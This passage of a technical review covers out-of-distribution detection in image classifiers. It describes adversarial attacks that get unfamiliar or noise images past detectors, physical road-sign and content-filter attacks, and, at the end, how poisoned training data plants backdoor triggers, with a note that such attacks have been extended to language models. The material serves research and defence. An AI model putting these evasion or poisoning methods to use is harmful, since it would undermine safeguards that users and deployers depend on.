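where φ is the vector of last-layer features, w_k is the weight vector for the class and θ_k is the angle between them. The weak or unusual feature combinations that unfamiliar images tend to produce show up here as a shorter φ, or as one that points less directly along any class's weight vector. Both effects usually lower confidence if the weight vectors are spread evenly.

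Pearce and colleagues tested the last condition by fixing the weight vectors in various arrangements and training the rest of the network on three classes of digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but only the evenly spread arrangement and the freely trained one gave a high AUROC for separating digits from pictures of clothing.

They then estimated where the remaining errors come from. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. For each network, they compared a softmax-based score with a density model, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features. If the density model catches an image that the softmax score misses, the image's features were unusual but the softmax layer failed to reflect that. They attributed the 4.2 points of AUROC lost in the softmax layer to such cases. They attributed the other 7.4 points, which the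 density model also lost, to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features, which no score computed from those features can correct.

This explains how the detector can remain useful even when average confidence on OOD inputs is high. The network assigns somewhat lower confidence to most unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, and the hardest cases are images it has already mapped onto a known class. The averages combine very different results across datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, overlap lowered detection performance by 17.5 points and the softmax layer lowered it by 2.0. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the reductions were 1.5 points from overlap and 9.7 from the softmax layer. The estimate counts any inaccuracy in the density model as overlap.

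Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned had almost no overlap, and the density model's average AUROC rounded to 100%. But the datasets in that test included satellite images, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart. Pearce and colleagues also limited their conclusions to OOD inputs that nobody had optimised against the network.

### Getting more out of the logits

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN. One of ODIN's two changes to the confidence score is to use a very high temperature, often T = 1,000. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

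Suppose a photograph of a dog gets the logits 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, and an unfamiliar image gets 6, 3 and 3. At temperature T = 1 the confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, so the unfamiliar image wrongly scores higher. At T = 1,000 they are 0.3347 and 0.3340, so the dog photograph scores higher, as it should. At high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog photograph and 3 for the unfamiliar image. At T = 1 the dog photograph scores lower because cat is a close second. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images often have such a runner-up because some known classes resemble each other.

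ODIN's second change is a small shift of every pixel in the direction that raises confidence:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)),

where S(x; T) is the confidence at temperature T and ε is the size of the shift. To a first approximation, this raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Familiar images tend to have larger gradients, so their scores rise more.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the FPR95 on cropped ImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3%. It did little for near-OOD inputs. When Liang and colleagues trained the same type of network on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs, ODIN cut the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. They also chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD test set. A developer facing unknown inputs would not have these images, although Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images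 seemed to matter little.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced confidence with a quantity called energy. With logits z_k, it is

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The detector rejects inputs with high energy. The connection with confidence is simple:

log(confidence) = z_max + E(x).

Familiar inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so adding the two, which gives the log of the confidence, cancels some of the useful information. For example, the logits 4, 1 and 0 and the logits −6, −9 and −10 both give a confidence of 0.94, but their negative energies are 4.07 and −5.93. Liu and colleagues report a real case in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

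Liu and colleagues argued that energy is aligned with how probable an input is under the training distribution. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit of an input changes its energy but not the training loss. The case for energy is therefore mostly empirical. Averaged over six OOD datasets, it cut the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51.0% to 33.0%, but AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 and fell on two of the six. Energy also fails far from the training data in the two-class example with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The negative energy there is about x for large x, so inputs look more familiar the farther they are from the training data.

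### Distance in feature space

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, and the score is

s(x) = −min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages. The detector finds the nearest class and rejects the input if even that class is too far away. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes deviations count less in directions where familiar images vary a lot. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

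*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes this distance at several layers and uses a small trained classifier to combine the results. At each layer, it first shifts the input slightly towards the nearest class, much as ODIN does.

Unlike softmax confidence, a distance score keeps falling as the features move away from the training data. However, it helps only if the unfamiliar image has unusual features.

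### Training on outliers

A developer who can retrain the network can show it examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second term to the training loss, computed on a collection of outliers. For classifiers, the usual form is

average of −log p_y(x) over training examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) over outliers,

where y is the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ sets the balance. The second term is smallest when every class has the same probability, 1/K. The paper reports that what the network learns from one set of outliers carries over to other kinds.

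Liu and colleagues developed a variant that uses energy. It penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. They compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 network, taking outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images with the CIFAR pictures removed. The averages over six OOD datasets were:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, ordinary training | 51.0% | 0.909 |
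| Energy, ordinary training | 33.0% | 0.919 |
| Confidence, outlier exposure | 8.5% | 0.983 |
| Energy, trained on outliers | 3.3% | 0.989 |

Training on outliers made far more difference than changing the score. But most of the test sets consisted of photographs of scenes, objects or textures, which a huge web collection is likely to cover.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found two drawbacks of outlier exposure. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a set of ImageNet pictures as outliers. Detection improved on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the outliers. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. Training a network to be unsure about anything unusual can also make it unsure about unusual pictures of classes it knows, such as dogs.

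### CEDA and ACET

Hein and colleagues used noise instead of collected photographs. In their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch is noise. The loss includes the log of the network's confidence on the noise, so the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those inputs.

CEDA covers only the noise images that happen to come up in training. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) covers their surroundings as well. For each noise image Z, it looks for the worst nearby image and penalises the confidence there:

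max over u with ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of log(confidence at u).

The condition means that no pixel differs from Z by more than 0.3. The search uses 40 steps of PGD. This is the special training that raised the scaling factors in the far-away experiment. The mean confidences for CIFAR-10 were:

| Input | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
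| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Optimised noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

CEDA reduced confidence to the minimum of 0.10 on plain noise but failed almost completely on optimised noise, so training on random noise alone did not prevent high confidence on nearby inputs. ACET reduced confidence on optimised noise to 0.11 and raised AUROC from 0.035 to 0.999, without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test used five times as many PGD steps as training but the same limit of 0.3 per pixel, so it does not show the effect of larger changes.

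Neither method helped with CIFAR-100, where ACET's FPR95 was 71.1%, compared with 71.5% for ordinary training. Photographs of new objects look much more like CIFAR-10 than like blurred noise, so training on noise does not train the network to distinguish them from CIFAR-10. ACET worked better on a network trained on house numbers, cutting confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.73 to 0.41 and on classrooms from 0.72 to 0.15. Training on noise can therefore lower confidence on real photographs, but it seems to do so mainly when they look unlike the training data.

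### Larger and pretrained models

CIFAR networks are small, and newer models learn much richer features. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, including ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXt V2. They used four scores based on the logits, among them confidence and energy. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar images were also accepted on average (a measure called FPR95).

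They also tested the effect of scale, with models up to the largest DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet images without labels. The task was to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To estimate how much information the models' features contained, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples from both sets. They called it an oracle because a real detector has no labelled OOD examples. Even with the largest model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect, and the best of six standard detectors did clearly worse.

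Scaling up helped, but slowly. Li and colleagues called the oracle's shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences in the same features that a linear one misses. Either way, the oracle outperformed the detectors, so the larger models contained useful information about which images were unfamiliar that the standard scores did not capture.

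### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues concluded that the problem is conceptual and that better scores will not fix it. Confidence and energy scores come from a classifier trained only to choose between known classes, and distance scores measure whether the classifier's features are unusual. Neither kind of score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

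Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. The scores did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures, which are unfamiliar but unambiguous. The same problem appeared in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, uncertainty scores accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets as familiar.

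Feature distances fail for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Pearce and colleagues found the same overlap.

Sometimes the network has the features needed to detect OOD inputs, but irrelevant features obscure them. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the OOD data, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

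They also examined several common remedies:

- **Bayesian methods** express uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as training data accumulates. In a test of the last-layer method of Kristiadi and colleagues, more familiar data made OOD detection worse, until it was nearly the same as for an ordinary network.
- **An extra "none" class** works when its training examples resemble the inputs that arrive later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "none", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters.
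- **Density models** estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, and a more accurate one can be a worse detector.

Li and colleagues gave a simple example of this last, surprising result. Familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model for the familiar numbers ranks inputs by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them by how small they are gives 0.92, because the OOD numbers are mostly larger. Only someone who already knew this about the OOD numbers would choose the second ranking.

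This fits the learnability theorems, under which detecting OOD inputs from familiar data alone is impossible without some assumption about those inputs. The critique is most convincing for near-OOD inputs. It is weaker against using a detector to filter out inputs that are plainly of the wrong kind, a task on which many of the scores above perform well. Li and colleagues also pointed out that detection is sometimes the wrong goal. A hospital may prefer a classifier that works on images from a new scanner to one that rejects them.

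### A flaw in one benchmark

Some poor results occur simply because the supposedly unfamiliar inputs were in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class, and got an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both the classifier's training data and the data used to fit the detector had included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC was 0.911.

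Balachandran proposed a check for this mistake. It flags a test set as suspect when a classifier given labelled examples separates the two groups almost perfectly but every ordinary detector scores below 0.65. In controlled tests, the check found 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated settings and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean ones. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considered difficult but not contaminated. So the mistake does not seem to explain the generally weak results on near-OOD benchmarks.

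Balachandran described the work as complementary to the critique by Li and colleagues, and the corrected experiments mostly support that critique. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier with labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The difference varied a lot. On the four document classes tested as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the classifier with labels. With posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware used as OOD inputs, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with labels reached 0.88.

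## Experiments on evasion with out-of-distribution inputs

An attacker who shows a classifier an unaltered, unfamiliar image has little control over the result. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured a mean confidence of 0.53 on unaltered OOD images and 0.99 on familiar ones. Other networks and image sets give higher averages, such as the 0.80 that Hein and colleagues measured on house numbers. But even a confident answer is of little use to an attacker who needs a different one. On handwritten digits, one CIFAR-10 class received an average probability of 0.62 and another received almost none. The predictions were more uneven on Gaussian noise, with one class at 0.97. An attacker who wanted that class could just send noise, but would have to alter the input to get any other class.

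### One change gives both the class and the confidence

The attacker takes an OOD image x, picks a target class T, and uses PGD to look for a change δ that minimises

−log p_T(x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

The usual limit is ε = 8/255, or 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. People can barely see a change this small, which is about a tenth of what Hein and colleagues allowed when they optimised noise. Each step of the attack raises the target's logit relative to the others. When the loss falls to 0.01, p_T is 0.99, so the network predicts the attacker's chosen class with high confidence.

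The same change defeats a detector that thresholds confidence, even if the attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. Confidence is never lower than p_T, so the detector accepts the image as soon as p_T passes the threshold.

Sehwag and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and reached 100% targeted success from both in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The network's average confidence in the target was at least 0.99 for every class and every source of OOD images.

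### Attacks on an adversarially trained network

The full study covered 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, the OOD images came from five sources: the other two training sets, VOC12 (a collection of images of everyday objects), 10,000 photographs from the internet, and Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value is random. The attacks ran for 100 to 1,000 steps, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network and its defence.

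The most informative target was a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which PGD alters each training image as harmfully as it can within the limit and the network learns to classify the result correctly. This cost some accuracy (87.2%, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network of the same design) but made familiar images much harder to attack. The success rates at ε = 8/255 were:

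| Starting images | Random target class | Least likely target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |

Attacks starting from noise were almost four times as effective as those starting from familiar images when the target class was random, but hardly better when the target was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Each noise image has nine possible random targets, one of which is this least likely class. If the random targets were evenly spread, the attack must have succeeded about 98% of the time on the other eight. So the attacker could make the network classify noise as nearly any class except the least likely one, and at ε = 16/255 the attack worked on that class too. Handwritten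 digits were worse starting points than familiar images, so unfamiliarity alone does not make an image useful to an attacker.

Sehwag and colleagues found an even larger difference with a defence that puts a proven upper bound on the error that small changes to familiar images can cause. On an MNIST network with this defence, targeted attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time when they started from digits and 79.0% when they started from noise. The proof still holds, because it covers only inputs close to familiar images.

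### Why the protection does not carry over

Adversarial training minimises the average, over training examples (x, y), of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p_y(x + δ).

Every term in the formula starts from a training image, so nothing penalises a confident answer near a noise image or a photograph of a new object. The network's behaviour there depends on how it happens to generalise.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) showed how the choice of training attacks affects robustness in a small two-dimensional example. Two squares contained the known classes and two others contained outliers, far enough apart for a perfect and fully robust solution. All the trained networks gave low confidence inside the outlier squares. The network trained only with attacks on familiar points correctly classified every point within the attacker's reach of a class square, but it still treated some points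 within reach of the outlier squares as familiar. The network trained only with attacks on outliers had the opposite weakness, and the network trained with both kinds of attack had neither.

The results for image networks are less clear-cut than those for the toy example. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone cut the success rate of attacks that started from unfamiliar photographs from 100% to roughly 45–55%, so some of the protection carries over.

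### Getting past the detector

Sehwag and colleagues then attacked ODIN, the detector that scores inputs by high-temperature confidence after a small shift. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered images from every OOD source. After an attack at 8/255, it missed 81.6% of the internet photographs, counting those that did not receive the target class. At 16/255, it missed more than 97% of images from every source except noise. The exception for noise depended on the network, since the same attack on a different CIFAR-10 network got almost all the noise past ODIN.

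Sehwag and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to give uniform probabilities on synthetic images near the class boundaries. It missed at most 47.5% of attacked images, and the rate did not come close to 100% even with no limit on pixel changes. Without that limit, an attacker could replace the image with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so PGD had failed to find inputs that would pass. They suspected that the network's gradients were of little use to PGD. If so, the result overstates how well the detector resists attack.

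None of these attacks aimed at the detector itself. That is enough when the detector relies on confidence, but a detector that measures distance in feature space could still reject an image with a confident label. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) attacked the classifier and detector together by minimising

λ · D(x) − log p_T(x),

where D(x) is the detector's measure of how unusual the input is and λ sets the balance between the two goals. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector accepted the image and the classifier gave it the target class. For six detectors on a CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was between 82.5% and 100% on all three sets of photographs. Two detectors still caught all the attacked noise. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other was an autoencoder, a network that tries to reconstruct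 its input and flags whatever it reconstructs badly.

Adversarial training of the classifier helped against these attacks, but it damaged detection of images that nobody had altered. The results for three of the detectors, with ImageNet pictures as OOD inputs, were:

| Detector | Unaltered images accepted, ordinary network | Attack success, ordinary network | Unaltered images accepted, adversarially trained | Attack success, adversarially trained |
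|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 100.0% | 72.8% | 20.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 87.1% | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1% | 100.0% | 68.6% | 32.5% |

Song and colleagues attributed the damage to the features. In a two-dimensional plot of the last layer, CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the other datasets in the ordinary network but overlapped with them considerably in the adversarially trained one. ODIN accepted only 49.2% of the attacked ImageNet images on the adversarially trained network, a lower rate than for unaltered ones, so the attack was counterproductive if the goal was only to get an unfamiliar image accepted under any label.

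### Adversarial training with a background class

Sehwag and colleagues proposed a defence that adds an extra class for unfamiliar images and applies adversarial training to this class as well. With 5,000 ImageNet images in the extra class, the success rate of targeted attacks starting from other ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 images instead cut the rate to 15.8%, so the protection can extend to images from a dataset not used in training.

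Training on one source of images doesn't always protect against attacks that start from another. Training on internet photographs left the success rate of attacks from VOC12 almost unchanged at 54.5%. Larger changes to the inputs also overcame much of the protection. At 16/255, 39.1% of attacks from ImageNet succeeded even against the network trained on ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 1% with one extra source and 3.1% with four. The method comes with no guarantees, and Sehwag and colleagues said that robustness to all OOD inputs remained the main challenge.

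### Worst-case outlier training

ACET, which lowers confidence at the worst point PGD can find near each noise image, was an early version of a more general method. Later methods use photographs as outliers. They keep the outlier exposure loss, but its second term becomes:

average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′ + δ) over outliers.

ATOM is a variant that puts the outliers in a separate class. ALOE also uses an attacker in the first term, so the network trains on altered familiar images too. HALO, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, has separate terms for accuracy on unaltered images and stability under attack, so the developer can adjust the balance between them.

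An attacker can aim at either side of a detector, by making unfamiliar images look familiar or by making familiar ones look unfamiliar. The second kind of attack causes false alarms and also ruins the ranking that AUROC measures. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted their attacks to each method and tested both kinds at 8/255. The AUROC figures for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 were:

| Method | No attack | Unfamiliar images attacked | Familiar images attacked | Both attacked |
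|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.906 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.914 | 0.498 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| TRADES (attacks on familiar images only) | 0.717 | 0.586 | 0.573 | 0.445 |
| ALOE | 0.738 | 0.537 | 0.508 | 0.319 |
| HALO | 0.834 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.489 |

ATOM was the best at detecting unaltered images but had almost no defence when the attacker altered familiar ones. HALO was the most robust of the five, but its AUROC on unaltered images was about 0.07 lower than that of outlier exposure, and it did no better than guessing when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. These methods also offer no guarantee, because they are trained against PGD, and a better search might find altered images that they handle worse.

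### Certified bounds on confidence

A certificate bounds the network's confidence by calculation instead of by searching for attacks. Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take when every pixel may vary by up to ε. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value is at least 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so after the ReLU step it lies between 0 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the final confidence under any attack within ε.

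The calculation assumes that all the inputs to a unit can take their worst values at once, which is usually impossible, so the limits it gives become looser with each layer. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trained networks to keep these limits low around outliers and reported almost no loss of accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) disagreed in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, pointing out that the method works only with rather shallow networks, which reached 91% on CIFAR-10, far below the best networks of the time, and does not scale to ImageNet.

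Their own method, ProoD, certifies only a small separate network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar. It combines this estimate, p(in | x), with the probabilities from any ordinary classifier:

p_k(x) = p(in | x) · p_k(x, classifier) + (1 − p(in | x)) / K.

If p(in | x) is at most q everywhere within ε of an image, the confidence there is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)q, even if the attacker completely fools the classifier. With ten classes and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.19. ProoD loses almost no accuracy because the classifier can have any depth. A constraint on the small network's last layer also prevents the overconfidence that ordinary ReLU networks show far from the training data.

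Each certificate covers one image and one size of change, so it doesn't guarantee a low q for the next unfamiliar image. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out attacks on familiar images. The changes a certificate can usefully cover are also small, and *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) judged that certified detectors could not yet compete with adversarially trained ones at the usual size of 8/255. The argument for certificates is that the alternatives have a poor record. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences by adapting the attacks better.

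### Which recent detectors faced adaptive attacks?

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, ran some of the toughest tests so far. They retested several robust detectors with 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, altering familiar and unfamiliar images and aiming directly at the detector's score. They also used Adaptive AutoAttack, a stronger automated set of attacks. One of the detectors was *RODEO* (2025), which trains on synthetic outliers that closely resemble the familiar images. Another, ATD, trains a separate detector on the features of an adversarially trained classifier. The AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 were:

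| Detector | No attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.115 |
| ATD | 0.820 | 0.371 | 0.348 |
| RODEO | 0.756 | 0.378 | 0.323 |
| AROS | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.764 |

Mirzaei and Mathis's own method, AROS, passes an image's features through a layer that follows a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z). Training pushes familiar features and synthetic outlier features towards separate stable resting points, so that a small disturbance should die away before it reaches the output. Without the stability terms in the loss, AUROC under PGD was only 0.176.

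AROS's result under attack is far better than any of the others, but it does not prove that the detector is robust. The stability theorem applies only within some unspecified distance of a resting point, and training encourages the condition the theorem requires without guaranteeing it. The figures also come from AROS's developers, and some of the older detectors looked much stronger in their own developers' tests than they do here. ALOE's tests used changes of only 1/255, and those of ATD and RODEO included easy OOD images such as handwritten digits.

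Several detectors need no retraining, which saves computation. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduced PRO, which perturbs each input to lower its score, on the grounds that the scores of unfamiliar images tend to change more. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked PRO by raising the scores of unfamiliar images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the AUROC of PRO's two versions on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.11 and 0.20. The 2025 paper recommends using PRO with an adversarially trained network, but this test used ordinary ones.

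Stoica and colleagues proposed ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of the input, takes the median, and raises the result if it is already high and the scores agree closely. Under the same attack, its versions had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.59, compared with 0.04 for plain confidence, but they stayed below 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Adding more noise makes ROSS more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. For one version, going from very little noise to the recommended level lowered the AUROC on those images from 0.91 to 0.85 and raised its AUROC under attack from 0.19 to 0.54.

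Most of these attacks targeted the underlying score, not ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues did try an adaptive attack on ROSS, at 4/255 and with five noisy copies, but it was weaker than the standard attack. They argued that averaging over random noise makes the attacker's gradient less precise. That may be right, but an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

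Two papers from October 2026 test attacks that alter familiar images rather than unfamiliar ones. *TriScore* (2026) introduces an OOD detector and reports tests with AutoAttack, but the attack targeted the classifier's loss rather than the detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) scores an input by how stable the decision is under small changes. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.73. Confidence had an AUROC of only 0.023 because the attacked images received higher confidence than almost all the clean ones. The paper includes an adaptive attack but does not test stronger ones or claim robustness.

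### Road signs, content filters and real attackers

Nearly all of these experiments give the attacker the network's weights and limit the change to each pixel. A successful attack is good evidence against a detector that is supposed to be robust, because it produces inputs that the detector gets wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how easily someone could attack a deployed system. Real attackers often lack the weights, and their changes may have to survive printing, distance and a camera, but they can also change each pixel by far more than 8/255. A noise image has no content to preserve, and Sehwag and colleagues kept the limit for such images mainly to measure how close a successful input lies to an arbitrary starting point.

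In *Rogue Signs* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues tested the attack on a road, still assuming that the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Their system looked for circular shapes in video frames, passed them to a classifier of German traffic signs and discarded low-confidence answers. The classifier usually gave ordinary logos low confidence and a label that changed with the viewing angle. The researchers optimised altered logos over many simulated angles, sizes and lighting conditions, then printed them as 30-inch posters and drove towards them at about 10 miles per hour.

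The classifier gave the logos the attacker's chosen label in 56.60% of the frames in which the system detected the sign. It did so in 95.24% of such frames for custom signs, which the researchers could colour almost as they liked within a chosen shape. They tested only two printed examples of each kind, and the percentages leave out frames in which the system detected nothing. Still, the large difference suggests that tests that tightly limit visible changes can understate what an attacker with a blank sign could do.

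Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai, using only the probabilities it returned. The model rates images as safe, suggestive, explicit, gore or drugs. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the model rated safe. With about 3,000 queries on average, they got every image into each of the four other categories, with a mean confidence of 0.7. Someone could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms. They did not try to get objectionable images rated safe.

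Some attacks use plainly visible objects instead of barely visible perturbations. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers put a printed lottery advertisement containing a speed-limit sign on the back of a car and followed it with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance camera. The camera reported a 30 km/h limit. In a second test it reported 50 km/h, apparently because it mistook one of the lottery numbers for a sign. A detector's AUROC at a perturbation size of 8/255 has little bearing on this kind of mistake, because the sign in the advertisement looks real and can be recognized as fake only from its surroundings.

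## Experiments that plant backdoors through training data

Since Gu and colleagues backdoored their road sign classifier, researchers have planted backdoors with far fewer poisoned examples, made those examples harder to spot, and extended the attack to language models.

### How a network learns a trigger

With poisoned examples in the training set, the total loss that training reduces is

Σ −log p_y(x) over clean examples + Σ −log p_T(x′) over poisoned examples.

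Here y is the label of a clean example, x′ is an input with the trigger added, and T is the target class. The training code computes both sums the same way, since a poisoned example is also an input with a label.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of stop signs, and ten of them contain a yellow square and are labeled "speed limit". A network that ignores the square cannot distinguish these ten from the rest. It minimizes its loss by giving every stop sign a 1% probability of being a speed-limit sign. Each poisoned photograph then adds 4.6 to the loss (−log 0.01), and all 1,000 together add about 56. A network that responds to the square can reduce this total to nearly zero.

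The network could also memorise the ten photographs one by one. But the square is the one feature that distinguishes all ten from the rest, so a small change to the weights that detect it lowers the loss on all of them at once. The square is also easy to learn because it looks much the same every time, while the signs vary in angle, size and lighting.

Gu and colleagues pictured a backdoored network as two networks in one. The first classifies the input, the second checks for the trigger, and a final step overrides the first network's output if the second finds the trigger. Their attacker could not change the network's design, so training had to fit both tasks into the same layers. In a digit classifier, they found first-layer filters that seemed only to detect the trigger. In a sign classifier, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when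 the trigger was present. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) similarly describes the backdoor as a secondary task that the network learns alongside its primary one.

Even a very simple model can learn a trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several classifiers on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. One was a linear support vector machine, which only adds up weighted pixel values. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% in every test. The linear model lost the most clean accuracy on the clothing pictures, dropping 3.3 points when 20% of the training data was poisoned.

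### The first experiments

Gu and colleagues first tested their attack on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. In one version of the attack, the trigger was meant to make the network label each digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. The network gave the attacker's label to 99.4% of triggered images. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.5%, the same as for a network trained without poisoned images. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

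On road signs, a picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger than the yellow square. The networks classified 94.2% of stop signs with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% for the bomb network and 90.2% for the flower network, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor.

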